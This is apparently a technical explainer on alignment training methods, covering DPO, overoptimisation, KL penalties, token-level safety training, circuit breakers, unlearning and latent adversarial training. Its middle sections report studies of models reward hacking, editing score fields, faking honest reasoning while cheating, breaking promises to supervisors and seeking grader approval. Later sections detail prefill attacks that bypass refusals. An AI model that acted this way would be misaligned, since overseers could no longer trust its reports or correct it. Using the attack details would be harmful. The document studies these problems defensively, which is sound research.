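The DPO loss doesn't specify where in the network a change happens. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) proposed an explanation of how DPO changes a model, using toxic language as the test case. Each neuron in a feed-forward block has a fixed value vector, and the block adds that vector to the residual stream in proportion to the neuron's activation. Some value vectors point in the direction that a toxicity probe detects. They found that DPO left these vectors almost unchanged, but small shifts in earlier layers made the corresponding neurons less active. The model seemed to have kept its ability to produce toxic text and learned to avoid using it.

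Later measurements showed that this mechanism explains only a small part of DPO's reduction in toxicity. In each of several models, *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) identified the 256 neurons whose value vectors were closest to the toxicity probe, fewer than 0.05% of all feed-forward neurons. It then used activation patching, running the original model with those neurons set to the activations they have after DPO. This reproduced between 2.5% and 24% of the reduction, depending on the model. The rest must come from elsewhere in the network.

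Inspecting a few known toxic neurons is therefore a poor way to check DPO. A developer could find that those neurons are barely active and still be unable to explain most of the model's improvement or be sure that it will last.

The weight changes from reinforcement learning can nevertheless have a simple structure. A standard method splits the change in a weight matrix into parts, each of which responds to one direction in the matrix's input and adds to one direction in its output. According to *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025), the largest part, called the rank-1 part, accounts for most of the gains in reasoning throughout training. It also changes so regularly that a method called AlphaRL can extrapolate it and reach the final performance in fewer training steps.

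The finding of a change in a single part and the finding of a change spread over thousands of neurons can both be true, because one output direction can involve every neuron in the layer a little. The first finding concerns reasoning after reinforcement learning and the second concerns toxicity after DPO, so the reasoning result doesn't show that alignment training is equally compact.

For a trait defined by activations, the second term of the Price equation also matters. Reinforcement learning can change a probe's average reading because the model writes different text or because it represents the same text differently. Soubki and colleagues separated these effects by training LoRA matrices only in the layers above the one they measured. A given text then always produced the same reading, so any change in the average came from the model writing different text. Ordinary training doesn't freeze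 the lower layers, so the average can change for both reasons.

### Overoptimisation

A reward model is most reliable on answers like those in its training data, and the policy moves away from these as it learns. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the consequences in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They let one large reward model stand in for human judges and trained smaller reward models on its choices. They then optimised policies against a small model and tracked the large one's score as well. The small model's score kept rising, but the large model's score rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, they fitted the large model's score with

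$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})},$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the small reward model. The curve peaks at $\log d = a/b - 1$ and is back at zero at $\log d = a/b$. Whatever the two constants are, a policy on this curve has lost its whole gain by the time $d$ is 2.7 times its value at the peak.

Developers can notice a falling score if they have a second, better judge, but *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes cases with less warning. In four controlled environments with loopholes, language models learned to look safe only in situations that resembled tests, to overclaim that their answers were correct, to copy text that an automatic metric favoured, or to edit a score field they could access. In some cases the ordinary performance score held steady or improved while the shortcut spread. Some shortcuts also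 carried over into further training or became harder to remove.

### What the KL penalty prevents

The effect of the penalty depends on how often the reference model already produces the unwanted answer. If the reference model gives a certain kind of answer with probability $q$, a policy that gives only that kind has a KL divergence of at least $-\log q$. Suppose one in a thousand of the reference model's answers is a cheating answer. A policy that always cheats can then have a divergence as low as 6.9, which at $\beta = 0.02$ reduces the reward by only 0.14. If cheating raises the reward by 1 point, the gain is much larger than the penalty.

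The penalty is far larger for nonsense. A policy that always writes one particular string of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 1 in 50,000 under the reference model, has a divergence of 1,082, which gives a penalty of 21.6 points at the same $\beta$. The penalty is therefore good at keeping the policy from drifting into gibberish that a reward model happens to score highly, but poor at preventing a short trick that the reference model sometimes produces. Gao and colleagues found that it reduced overoptimisation no more than stopping training earlier would. It also doesn't keep the activations close to the reference model's, since models with nearly the same output probabilities can have very different internals.

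*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* tests whether the penalty prevents hacks. Golechha, Black and Bloom, at the UK AI Security Institute, trained four open models, with 7 to 120 billion parameters, on hard programming problems with three loopholes, one of which was to end the program with a success code before the tests ran. The prompts described the hacks and told the models not to use them. All four models learned to hack under most of the penalty weights tested ($\beta$ = 0, 0.005 and 0.02).

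The penalty did change what the models wrote before the hack. At the higher setting, their reasoning more often described an honest attempt at the problem while the code cheated. The arithmetic above suggests a reason. The penalty applies to every token, and the reasoning contains many more tokens than the hack, so a policy can avoid most of the penalty by keeping its reasoning close to the reference model's and changing only the code. If this is the cause, the penalty made these hacks harder to catch by monitoring the reasoning.

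Golechha and colleagues also looked for emergent misalignment, broad bad behaviour that can follow training on something narrow. They report more of it in models trained without the penalty, which reasoned openly about the hack. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo model was an exception, with an overall misalignment rate of 4.0% without the penalty and 4.3% at the highest penalty setting. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports models that learned a wide range of hacks but showed almost no other misalignment.

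### Reward-seeking

A model can learn a particular hack without any notion of a reward. It can also learn, more generally, to work out what its grader (the process that scores its answers) will reward and do that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls this reward-seeking. When the grader rewards what the developers intended, an answer-level score can't detect reward-seeking, because a reward-seeker and a well-meaning model give the same answers.

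Their test changes what the model believes about its grader and measures whether its behaviour follows. A model might recognise a claim in its prompt as a test, so they fine-tune it on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts that treat the claim as fact. Claims about the grader alone would be ambiguous. A model that learns that its grader likes a certain coding style might infer that users like it too, and adopt the style for their sake. The documents therefore set the grader $G$ against another authority $D$, such as the users or OpenAI's leadership. One copy of the model learns that $G$ favours feature $f$ and $D$ its opposite, and a second copy learns the reverse. The measure is

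$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f).$$

The longer account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), first checks the method on models trained to please either the grader or users. On short Python tasks, a version of gpt-oss-120b trained to please its grader favoured the grader over users by a gap of 81 percentage points. A version trained to please users behaved as expected on those tasks, but leaned slightly towards the grader on three other sets of tasks, as the original model did. Training in reward hacking raised the average gap on one coding feature from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5, whose hacking was weaker.

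The main experiment used four checkpoints (saved stages) from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that contained no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the grader's influence on neutral style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, grew during the run. When the documents described conflicting preferences from two other authorities, the gaps changed comparatively little, so greater responsiveness to documents in general doesn't fully explain the growth. The growth was clear on two of the four main evaluations, but the results were mixed on the other two.

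Højmark and colleagues also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and was then given a coding task that required it. A late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time if the documents had taught it that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% if they had taught it that the grader rewards honesty. For an early checkpoint, the rates were 40% and 24%. A second test, about falsifying records, showed the same pattern. The late checkpoint's rate was already close to 87% before it received any documents, so most of the gap came from the documents about honesty lowering that rate.

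These results come from one model family. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) was the first attempt to find the effect elsewhere. It applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and the effect did not replicate. Reward-seeking may depend on the scale or mix of training, which differ between the two models. However, OpenAI found related evidence in other runs: o3 and newer models reasoned more about how their tasks were graded or overseen as capabilities training went on, in games as well as in evaluations.

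The mix of training also matters in theory. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and others at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. *Physics of RL* proposes the hypothesis that variety is one such pressure, with more varied training making reward-seeking more likely to emerge. A simplified calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose a trick that works in only one environment starts out 100 times as common as reward-seeking, and a full run of reinforcement multiplies the weight of any successful strategy by 400. With one environment, both grow by the same factor, so the trick remains 100 times as common. With ten environments, the trick gets only a tenth of the reinforcement. Because growth compounds, its weight grows only 1.8-fold. Reward-seeking still gets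 all the reinforcement, so it grows 400-fold and ends up more than twice as common.

The hypothesis in *Physics of RL* comes from a mathematical toy model. In this model, enough variety in training can make reward-seeking reasoning dominant, however rare it is at the start. The boundary between where it becomes dominant and where it doesn't is roughly a straight line on logarithmic axes. The calculation assumes that this general strategy earns about as much in each environment as the specialised trick. Its advantage shrinks if reasoning about the grader is slower or more error-prone than doing the task.

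Models can also learn good conduct as a general strategy. OpenAI used reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios to train models for beneficial traits, and found improvements on dozens of benchmarks, including some in domains outside the training. The gains persisted under adversarial pressure. But a reward-seeking model would also do well on any benchmark where it expected a grader to reward good conduct, so the contrastive test would be a useful check on models trained this way.

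## Scoring individual tokens

DPO can't single out one wrong digit in a page of medical advice, because a single coefficient scales the corrections to the whole page. Supervised fine-tuning can, since it has a target for every token of a written answer:

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_t \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

This sum equals minus the logarithm of the answer's total probability, but it still counts as a token-level loss because it splits into a separate term for each token. The error at each position depends only on the model's probabilities there, not on how well it predicts the other tokens. DPO puts similar sums inside a sigmoid, so the error at each position also depends on the probabilities of the other tokens. BCT also uses the supervised loss.

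The supervised loss requires a complete example answer. Every context in which the model is scored comes from that example, so the model never has to continue from its own mistakes.

### Dividing credit within an answer

Developers often have a reward but no example answer. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) describes the case where the reward $R$ arrives only at the end of the answer. The training software may keep a running estimate of the reward, but if that estimate is small compared with $R$, the advantage of token $t$ in an answer of $T$ tokens is about $\gamma^{T-t}R$. The discount factor $\gamma$ is close to 1, so most tokens get a correction in the same direction.

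A good running estimate of the expected reward would make the credit much more specific. If $V_t$ is the expected reward after $t$ tokens, token $t$ gets a credit of $V_t - V_{t-1}$, and the credits add up to $R - V_0$. The same calculation works for whole steps. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving a problem at the start, and its chances after each of four steps are 60%, 60%, 10% and 0. The steps receive credits of +0.1, 0, −0.5 and −0.1. GRPO would give every token of this failed solution the same advantage, including those in the helpful first step.

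Process rewards score the steps of a solution, either in addition to its result or instead of it. People can mark the steps, but they need a rule for where each step ends, and following the argument takes longer than checking the final answer. Software can instead sample several completions from the end of each step and count how many succeed. Eight completions for each of the four steps would require 32 extra answers. At a true success rate of 60%, each estimate would still have a standard error of 17 percentage points, too coarse to detect the first step's 10-point gain.

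If the software scores a solution by adding up the raw chance of success at each step, repetition raises the score. A solution that restates one promising step eight times at 60% collects 4.8 points, while a solution that takes the step once collects 0.6. Repetition earns nothing if the software adds up the changes in that chance from one step to the next.

Token-level reward models score every token. They need labels for individual words or passages, or a way to derive such labels from judgements of whole answers. DPO's log-ratio is already a sum over tokens, so token-level versions of DPO can use $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ at one position as that token's reward. They can weight the tokens differently or apply a KL penalty at each position. A comparison between two whole answers doesn't determine the weights, so these have to come from another source, such as an annotator's markings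 or a second model.

### When the first token decides

Assigning credit to individual tokens doesn't help at positions that training never reaches. Suppose a model answers a dangerous request with either "Sorry, I can't help" or "Sure, here is how", and developers fine-tune it on the refusal. For simplicity, assume that every token after the first has a probability of 0.90 and that training doesn't change the model's predictions in contexts missing from the data.

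| Context after the request | Next token | Before training | After training | In the training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | "Sorry" | 0.02 | 0.99 | Yes |
| None | "Sure" | 0.98 | 0.01 | As the alternative to "Sorry" |
| "Sorry" | "," | 0.90 | 0.90 | Yes |
| "Sorry," | "I" | 0.90 | 0.90 | Yes |
| "Sure" | "," | 0.90 | 0.90 | No |
| "Sure," | "here" | 0.90 | 0.90 | No |
| "Sure, here" | "is" | 0.90 | 0.90 | No |
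| "Sure, here is" | "how" | 0.90 | 0.90 | No |

Before training, the first token of the refusal, "Sorry", contributes 3.91 to the loss and the other four tokens together contribute 0.42, so "Sorry" accounts for 90% of the total. Training cuts the probability of the harmful answer from 0.64 to 0.007, and all of this improvement comes from the first token. In a prefilled answer, someone else writes the opening and the model continues it. If the opening is "Sure", the rest of the harmful answer has a probability of 0.66, the same as before training.

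Reinforcement learning could correct the later positions, because the model sometimes writes "Sure" itself. It does so in 98% of its samples at first, but in only 1% after it has learned to refuse. Even those samples don't help if the first token has already determined how harmful the answer will be. *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?* (Young, 2026) proves this for training that minimises an answer-level harm score. The gradient at each position equals the covariance between the expected harm after the token and the gradient of the token's log-probability, so it is zero once no later token can change the expected harm. The strict result requires harm to be fully determined by that point, and it covers only the gradient at each position. Since all positions share the same weights, an update at the first token can still change the model's behaviour at the tenth.

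DPO does cover the lower rows of the table if the harmful answer is the rejected one, but its corrections there are small. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) explains why later corrections are small in both DPO and supervised fine-tuning. Once an answer is under way, the base model (the model before alignment training) already predicts its continuation well. In the example, the correction to "Sorry" is proportional to 1 − 0.02 = 0.98, and the correction to each later token to 0.10. The paper's proof assumes later probabilities close to 1. In the two Llama base models measured, the probabilities rose sharply after the opening but levelled off around 0.5, so real gradients should weaken at later positions without vanishing.

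### Shallow safety alignment in real models

The toy model resembles shallow safety alignment, the term Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) used in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* for training that changes a model's probabilities mainly over the first few tokens of its answer. Given 330 harmful instructions, Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Its base model, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time, but only 2.1% when the researchers prefilled "I apologize, but I cannot". The same opening cut the rate for the base version of Gemma 7B from 85.4% to 1.0%. Models learn from ordinary text how to continue a refusal, so safety training can succeed just by making them start one.

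Qi and colleagues measured the KL divergence between the aligned and base models at each token of harmful answers to the same instructions, to see where the training had its effect. The divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later on. As a result, prefilling the start of an answer could bypass the training. Llama-2-7B-Chat almost never complied when it wrote its own opening, but it gave harmful output in 42.1% of cases when prefilled with five tokens of a harmful answer, and in 57.0% when prefilled with forty.

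Qi and colleagues trace the gap to the training data. A person writing example answers has no reason to begin with harmful instructions and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal rarely produces a harmful opening, so training rarely penalizes one.

Later fine-tuning also did the most damage to the opening tokens. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 100 harmful examples, the loss, the gradient and the change in probabilities were largest over the first few tokens. The rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six gradient steps.

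### Training on recoveries

Their first remedy fills in the missing contexts. A recovery example contains a harmful request, the first $k$ tokens of a harmful answer, and then a refusal. The harmful tokens are context only, and the loss counts the refusal:

$$-\log \pi(r \mid x, h_{\le k}).$$

In half the examples $k$ is 0, which is ordinary refusal training, and in the other half it is a random number from 1 to 100. Qi and colleagues used 256 such requests. They also included harmless instructions paired with the model's original responses, to keep the model from refusing those as well.

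This training raised the divergence from the base model at later tokens, as intended. The success rate of prefilling attacks fell from 42.1% to 2.8% with five prefilled tokens and from 57.0% to 4.5% with forty. The training also helped against attacks that it didn't imitate. The success rate fell from 36.5% to 18.4% for an attack that searches for a suffix to add to the request, and from 54.9% to 11.3% for one that changes the sampling settings. The model's win rate on a test of general usefulness fell slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%. The model remained vulnerable to deliberate fine-tuning on harmful examples.

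### A penalty that varies by position

The second remedy is for developers who let customers fine-tune an aligned model. It resembles a token-level DPO without the rejected answer:

$$-\sum_t \frac{2}{\beta_t} \log \sigma\!\left(\beta_t \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\right).$$

The gradient of Qi and colleagues' token-level loss is the ordinary supervised gradient multiplied by a weight, $2\sigma(-\beta_t d_t)$, where $d_t$ is the rise in the token's log-probability since fine-tuning began. The weight starts at 1 and shrinks as the token becomes more likely. They set $\beta_t$ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 after that. If a token's log-probability has risen by 2, its weight is 0.54 at the first position, 0.04 at the second through fifth, and 0.90 later. Fine-tuning can therefore keep changing the body of an answer after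 it has almost stopped changing the opening.

After fine-tuning on the 100 harmful examples, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful answers 4.6% of the time with the constrained loss and 88.9% with the standard one. When the data taught it to obey every order, the rates were 8.1% and 79.5%. Even on a harmless summarisation dataset, the standard loss raised the harmful rate to 23.4%, against 3.2% with the constrained loss, and the quality of the summaries was nearly the same. The main drawback was in school mathematics, where the constrained loss gave Llama 37.4% accuracy instead of 41.7%, though Gemma's accuracy did not fall.

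A fixed list of positions suits models whose refusals always start the same way. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) instead selects the 50 vocabulary tokens whose probabilities differ most between the safety-aligned and base models.

### Later tests

Newer models show the same pattern by position. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, measured a KL divergence of about 1.8 at the start of the answer for Llama 3.1 8B, falling to about 0.5 later. At every generation step, they then lowered the scores of tokens that the base model favoured more than the aligned model did. This cut the success rate of four-token prefills from 47.5% to 0.2%. The tokens were mostly punctuation, formatting and common words, so the late difference between the two models evidently involves much more than harmful vocabulary.

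*Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (2026) found that every recent open-weight model it evaluated was vulnerable to prefilling, including models that largely resisted ordinary harmful requests.

Recovery training depends heavily on the contexts it covers. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) prefilled 500 tokens of harmful text, far beyond the range Qi and colleagues had trained on. A recovery-trained Gemma 2 9B refused 47% to 61% of the time, depending on the dataset, while the ordinary version refused at most 1.3% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate fell below 25% after 100 tokens.

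Lyu and colleagues placed a short passage of harmful text partway through a refusal, rather than at the opening, and had Llama-2-7B-Chat continue. They also trained a version of the model on recoveries from such interruptions, using the worst of 32 positions for each example. The table gives the percentage of harmful outputs after 25 or 100 tokens of harmful text.

| Further training | At the start, 25 | At the start, 100 | Partway, 25 | Partway, 100 |
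|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals only | 75.3 | 84.3 | 76.6 | 85.8 |
| Recoveries from harmful openings | 3.8 | 20.9 | 18.4 | 34.3 |
| Recoveries from interruptions | 6.5 | 21.2 | 2.7 | 5.9 |

Recovery from harmful openings only partly carried over to interruptions. The first row also shows that beginning with a refusal gives little protection on its own. This is a problem for Young's proposed recovery penalty, which penalises the model at every position for not writing a word such as "Sorry". At full optimisation, the penalty adds a constant to the log-odds of such words. If the base model would write one 1% of the time, a constant of 5 raises this to 60%. But the loss only measures whether the model writes such a word, so a model could write "Sorry" and then continue following the instructions.

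Evidence suggests that standard objectives can have at least some effect on later positions. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly DPO suppressed the tokens of unsafe answers. At positions 20 to 100, suppression averaged 3.3 with ordinary DPO and 9.0 with a version that presented the training data in stages. The staged version also resisted prefilling better, without a new kind of loss.

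Good protection also doesn't have to be spread evenly across tokens. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to assess the request and write down a decision before it answers. The divergence between the aligned and unaligned models then builds up over the assessment, peaks near the decision and fades afterwards. The model still decides in one place, but it now does so after the assessment instead of in a stock opening phrase.

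Prefill tests are also becoming harder to interpret. UK AISI reports that Claude Opus 4.5, when asked, detected 9% to 35% of prefills that went against its preferences, with no false alarms. Models often returned to their usual behaviour without mentioning the prefill. A model may therefore refuse in such a test because it noticed text it didn't write, as well as because it learned to recover.

A model can keep information about harm in its activations even while it writes harmful text. Partway through an answer, Zhang and colleagues reinserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn. A probe on the activations at that marker separated harmful from harmless conversations with over 99.5% accuracy, and still worked after prefills of 2,500 tokens. Reinserting the marker was enough to bring Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate back above 95%, because its safety training had tied refusal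 to the start of a turn.

### What token losses write into activations

A token-level loss does not directly constrain activations, but it can change them in obvious ways. Julian Minder and colleagues showed this in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (October 2025). They studied 33 models fine-tuned for narrow purposes, such as instilling false facts about baking cakes or teaching the model to hide a secret word. Six of the models showed emergent misalignment after fine-tuning on bad advice.

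They ran each fine-tuned model and its original on 10,000 pieces of unrelated web text and averaged the difference between their middle-layer activations at each of the first five tokens. When they translated these averages into words, 20% to 80% of the top 20 words were relevant to the fine-tuning, depending on the model. Adding the difference as a steering vector made the fine-tuned model write text similar to its training data, even when the prompt asked for a joke about a barista.

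A GPT-5 agent that had this information and could ask the models five questions identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning in 91% of cases. An agent without the information did so in 39% of cases, even with 50 questions.

The form of the gradient may explain why a constant difference appears. If a layer adds a fixed vector $b$ to its output, the gradient for $b$ is the sum of the errors $\delta_i$ over all positions. When every training text is about baking, many of these errors share a component that makes baking words more likely. Summed over 10,000 tokens, the shared component grows 10,000-fold, while unrelated components of similar size mostly cancel and grow about 100-fold. A single fixed vector that favours baking words can therefore lower the loss at thousands of positions at once.

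Minder and colleagues found evidence for this explanation when they replaced the fine-tuned activations along the difference direction with the original ones. The loss on the fine-tuning data rose in all three models they tested, so the trace was helping on that data. On general text, the loss fell in two of the three, as expected from overfitting. Mixing one part ordinary web text with ten parts fine-tuning data weakened the trace considerably, and with equal parts the agent could no longer reliably identify the purpose. But mixing in web text also made the small Llama model learn the false facts less well.

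Researchers often use such narrowly trained models as stand-ins for models that pick up bad behaviour in ordinary training. Minder and colleagues warn that the stand-ins may be unrealistic, since training in the style of a normal chat model left little or no detectable trace. A detection method that works on the stand-ins might be finding traces left by a uniform dataset. The warning may also apply to Højmark and colleagues' reward-seeking tests, which used models fine-tuned on invented documents, like 20 of the 33 models here. It is unknown whether such traces affected those results.

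### Fine-tuning as a near-constant vector

*Why Steering Works* (2026) shows that adding the same vector to the activations on every input is equivalent to changing a bias, the fixed vector in a layer's formula. If fine-tuning mostly makes such a change, a single vector should be able to reproduce its effect.

*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) tested this on models that apply what they learned in fine-tuning to quite different questions. It took 20 vectors recording how LoRA changed the activations on a prompt like those in the training data, reduced them to one vector, and added that vector to the original model. In early layers the vector matched LoRA's performance on a task about functions, but its results varied more and it generalised less well. LoRA had learned something close to a steering vector, with some dependence on the input.

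Answer-level rewards can produce the same kind of solution. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025), reinforcement learning that trained only steering vectors improved mathematics scores about as much as full fine-tuning for nearly all combinations of model and dataset. Where steering vectors fell short, LoRA usually matched full fine-tuning. Steering vectors probably worked this well because the base models could already do most of the reasoning, and training only had to make them more likely to use it.

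Results from image and video models suggest when one vector is too little. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) found that steering vectors recovered 111.9% of the gain from reinforcement learning in one model. When supervised fine-tuning taught a model to draw six invented people, the vectors recovered only 68% to 83% of the gain in likeness, and a LoRA of the same size did better. The two cases differ in both the loss and the novelty of the task, so the shortfall may come from having to learn new faces rather than from token-by-token or pixel-by-pixel training.

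A layer outputs its input $x$ plus its result $F(x)$. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) points out that fine-tuning the layer changes only $F(x)$, while steering its output acts on the sum $x + F(x)$. The two methods can therefore express different functions, and in the paper's experiments, training both together performed better than training either alone.

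## Scoring internal activations directly

Fine-tuning on text changes a model's activations as a by-product. An activation-level loss trains them directly, so it has to specify how they should change. ACT has a natural target, the activations on a clean prompt. Circuit breakers, RMU and representation bending have no such target for harmful text, so they push the activations on it away from their original values. This is intended to stop the rest of the network from using them. A second term in the loss keeps the activations on harmless text close to their original values.

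### Circuit breakers

Many different prompts can trick a model into giving harmful instructions, but the instructions are much the same each time. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, reasoned that the model's internal states while writing them should be similar too, so disrupting those states should work even against unseen attacks.

Their method, representation rerouting, runs each text through two copies of the model: the frozen original and a copy with trainable LoRA matrices. If $h$ is the trained copy's activation at some position and $h_0$ is the original's, the loss on harmful text is

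$$L_{\text{reroute}} = \max\big(0,\ \cos(h, h_0)\big), \qquad \cos(h,h_0) = \frac{h \cdot h_0}{\|h\|\,\|h_0\|}.$$

The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, at which point this loss has no further effect. The loss on harmless text is the distance $\|h - h_0\|$. During training, the weight on the rerouting loss falls from $\alpha$ to $\alpha/2$, and the weight on the harmless-text loss rises from 0 to $\alpha/2$.

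Zou and colleagues applied the losses at layers 10 and 20 of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. The rerouting loss covered the tokens of both the request and the answer. Training took 150 steps, or about 20 minutes on one GPU. An uncensored language model wrote the harmful examples. The harmless set contained ordinary conversations and XSTest, a collection of safe requests that sound dangerous.

Llama 3 already refused most harmful requests, so Zou and colleagues added refusals to the set of behaviors that training preserves. They also trained on harmful answers without the requests that led to them, because a request could trigger a refusal instead of the harmful internal state they wanted to disrupt. Adding these answers cut the average success rate of attacks from 5.8% to 2.5%.

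The earlier two-number example, where the behaviour is the sum of the two numbers, shows how rerouting can fail. Rerouting works well from $h_0$ = (1, 1), since a vector at right angles to it, such as (1, −1), has a sum of zero. It can fail completely from (2, 0), because (0, 2) is at right angles to it and has the same sum. A random direction is unlikely to preserve the behaviour like this in a residual stream 4,096 numbers wide, where its cosine with any given direction is typically about 0.016. But training doesn't choose directions at random, and the loss doesn't rule out a new direction that later layers can still use.

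In the original evaluation, Zou and colleagues tested the models with direct harmful requests and nine kinds of attack. The average success rate fell from 76.7% to 9.8% for Mistral and from 38.1% to 3.8% for Llama, with almost no change in general ability. The success rate of prefilling on Llama fell from 84.9% to 3.3%. Llama's refusal rate on 500 harmless requests from real chatbot users rose from 2.2% to 6.2%.

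Zou and colleagues also tried leaving the model unchanged and stopping it whenever a probe detected harmful activations. They trained the probe on the same data and set its threshold to give the same 6.2% refusal rate. Over five of the tests, average attack success on Llama was 32.6% for the original model, 6.8% with a small neural network as the probe, and 3.1% with rerouting. The probe therefore gave much of the benefit without an activation-level loss, although the attackers didn't know about it or try to evade it.

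### Representation misdirection for unlearning

Circuit breakers try to stop a model from producing harmful text. Unlearning tries to take away the knowledge it would need. Representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU, sends the activations on a dangerous subject to a meaningless place:

$$L_{\text{RMU}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}} \sum_t \|h(t) - c\,u\|^2 + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}} \sum_t \|h(t) - h_0(t)\|^2.$$

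Here $u$ is a random vector of length 1, fixed throughout training, and $c$ is a constant that sets the target's length. According to *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025), the entries of $u$ come from the range between 0 and 1 before scaling, so none is negative. An adaptive version sets the target's length in proportion to the original activation's, so no single value of $c$ has to suit every text.

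If the forget loss reached zero, every token of a text about, say, dangerous viruses would have the same vector at the chosen layer. Later layers couldn't distinguish one question about viruses from another. But the earlier layers could still process the text as before, and the later layers would keep whatever they had stored.

*The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced the approach together with a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help people build weapons or carry out cyberattacks. Guessing scores 25% on the test. Instead of a random target, the first version of the approach used the original activation plus a multiple of the difference between the activations for "You are a novice at" a subject and "You are an expert at" it. The text to forget was biology papers and documents about hacking, and the text to retain came from Wikipedia. The loss applied at one layer, and training changed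 only that layer and the two before it.

This version cut the biology score of Zephyr 7B from 65.5% to 29.3%, while its score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. But the model also lost much of its knowledge of introductory virology and computer security. Probes trained on its activations did hardly better than chance on the dangerous questions, and the paper presented this as evidence that the method does more than hide the knowledge. Probes can't show this conclusively, though, because knowledge can remain in the weights without reaching the activations.

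The choice between a random target and a right angle seems to depend on the model. When Zou and colleagues used the RMU loss in their own training, it failed to converge on Llama 3. On Mistral it reduced attack success to 2.8%, compared with 7.0% for rerouting, but the model scored 7.1 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, compared with 7.5 for the rerouted model and 7.6 for the original.

### Representation bending

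Yousefpour, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety*, combined four terms:

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\|v_s\| - \alpha\|v_u\| - \beta\,\overline{\cos}(A_u) + \gamma\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi).$$

The vectors $v_s$ and $v_u$ are the changes in activations since the start of training, on safe and unsafe text. The first two terms keep the safe change small and make the unsafe change large. The third term uses $\overline{\cos}$, the average cosine between pairs of activations on $A_u$, a set of harmful requests followed by either harmful answers or refusals, to push all of these activations towards one direction. The refusals also count as safe text, and the first term keeps activations on safe text close to their starting values, so the shared direction should end up close to that of a refusal. The last term is a KL penalty on the model's outputs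 for safe text, so the method combines activation-level and token-level losses.

Yousefpour and colleagues drew 10,000 examples from each of three datasets, trained LoRA matrices, and got the best results by applying the activation terms from layer 20 onwards. The second term has no minimum, since pushing unsafe activations further away always lowers it, so the number of steps and the balance between the terms matter a great deal. They report that the results are sometimes sensitive to the coefficients.

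The trained Llama 3 continued with random tokens when its response was prefilled with the start of a deceptive email. This stops the harm, but a user whose harmless request triggered the same behavior would get gibberish instead of an explanation.

### Latent adversarial training

Latent adversarial training, or LAT, changes activations during training but computes its loss on outputs. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, split the model into two parts. The first, $f$, turns the prompt into activations, and the second, $g$, turns the activations into an answer. For each prompt, an adversary searches for a small change $\delta$ to the activations that makes a harmful answer $\tilde{y}$ as likely as possible:

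$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L\big(g(f(x)+\delta),\, \tilde{y}\big).$$

Training then adjusts the weights so that the model gives the good answer $y$ in spite of the change:

$$\min_\theta L\big(g(f(x)+\delta^*),\, y\big).$$

The loss $L$ can be any output loss. Sheshadri and colleagues used a token-level loss to teach refusals and an answer-level loss, DPO, to remove backdoors. In both cases, the gradient starts at the logits. Circuit breakers, RMU and representation bending all penalise activations for their position in activation space, whereas LAT allows any activations from which the model still refuses when they are perturbed.

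In the two-number example, the most damaging $\delta$ of length 1 points along $u$ = (1, 1) and adds 1.41 to the behaviour. An ordinary output loss would only require the behaviour to reach zero. To keep it from rising above zero under this attack, LAT has to lower it to −1.41 or make the later layers respond less to that direction. Either change leaves a safety margin, which may also help against attacks that training didn't include.

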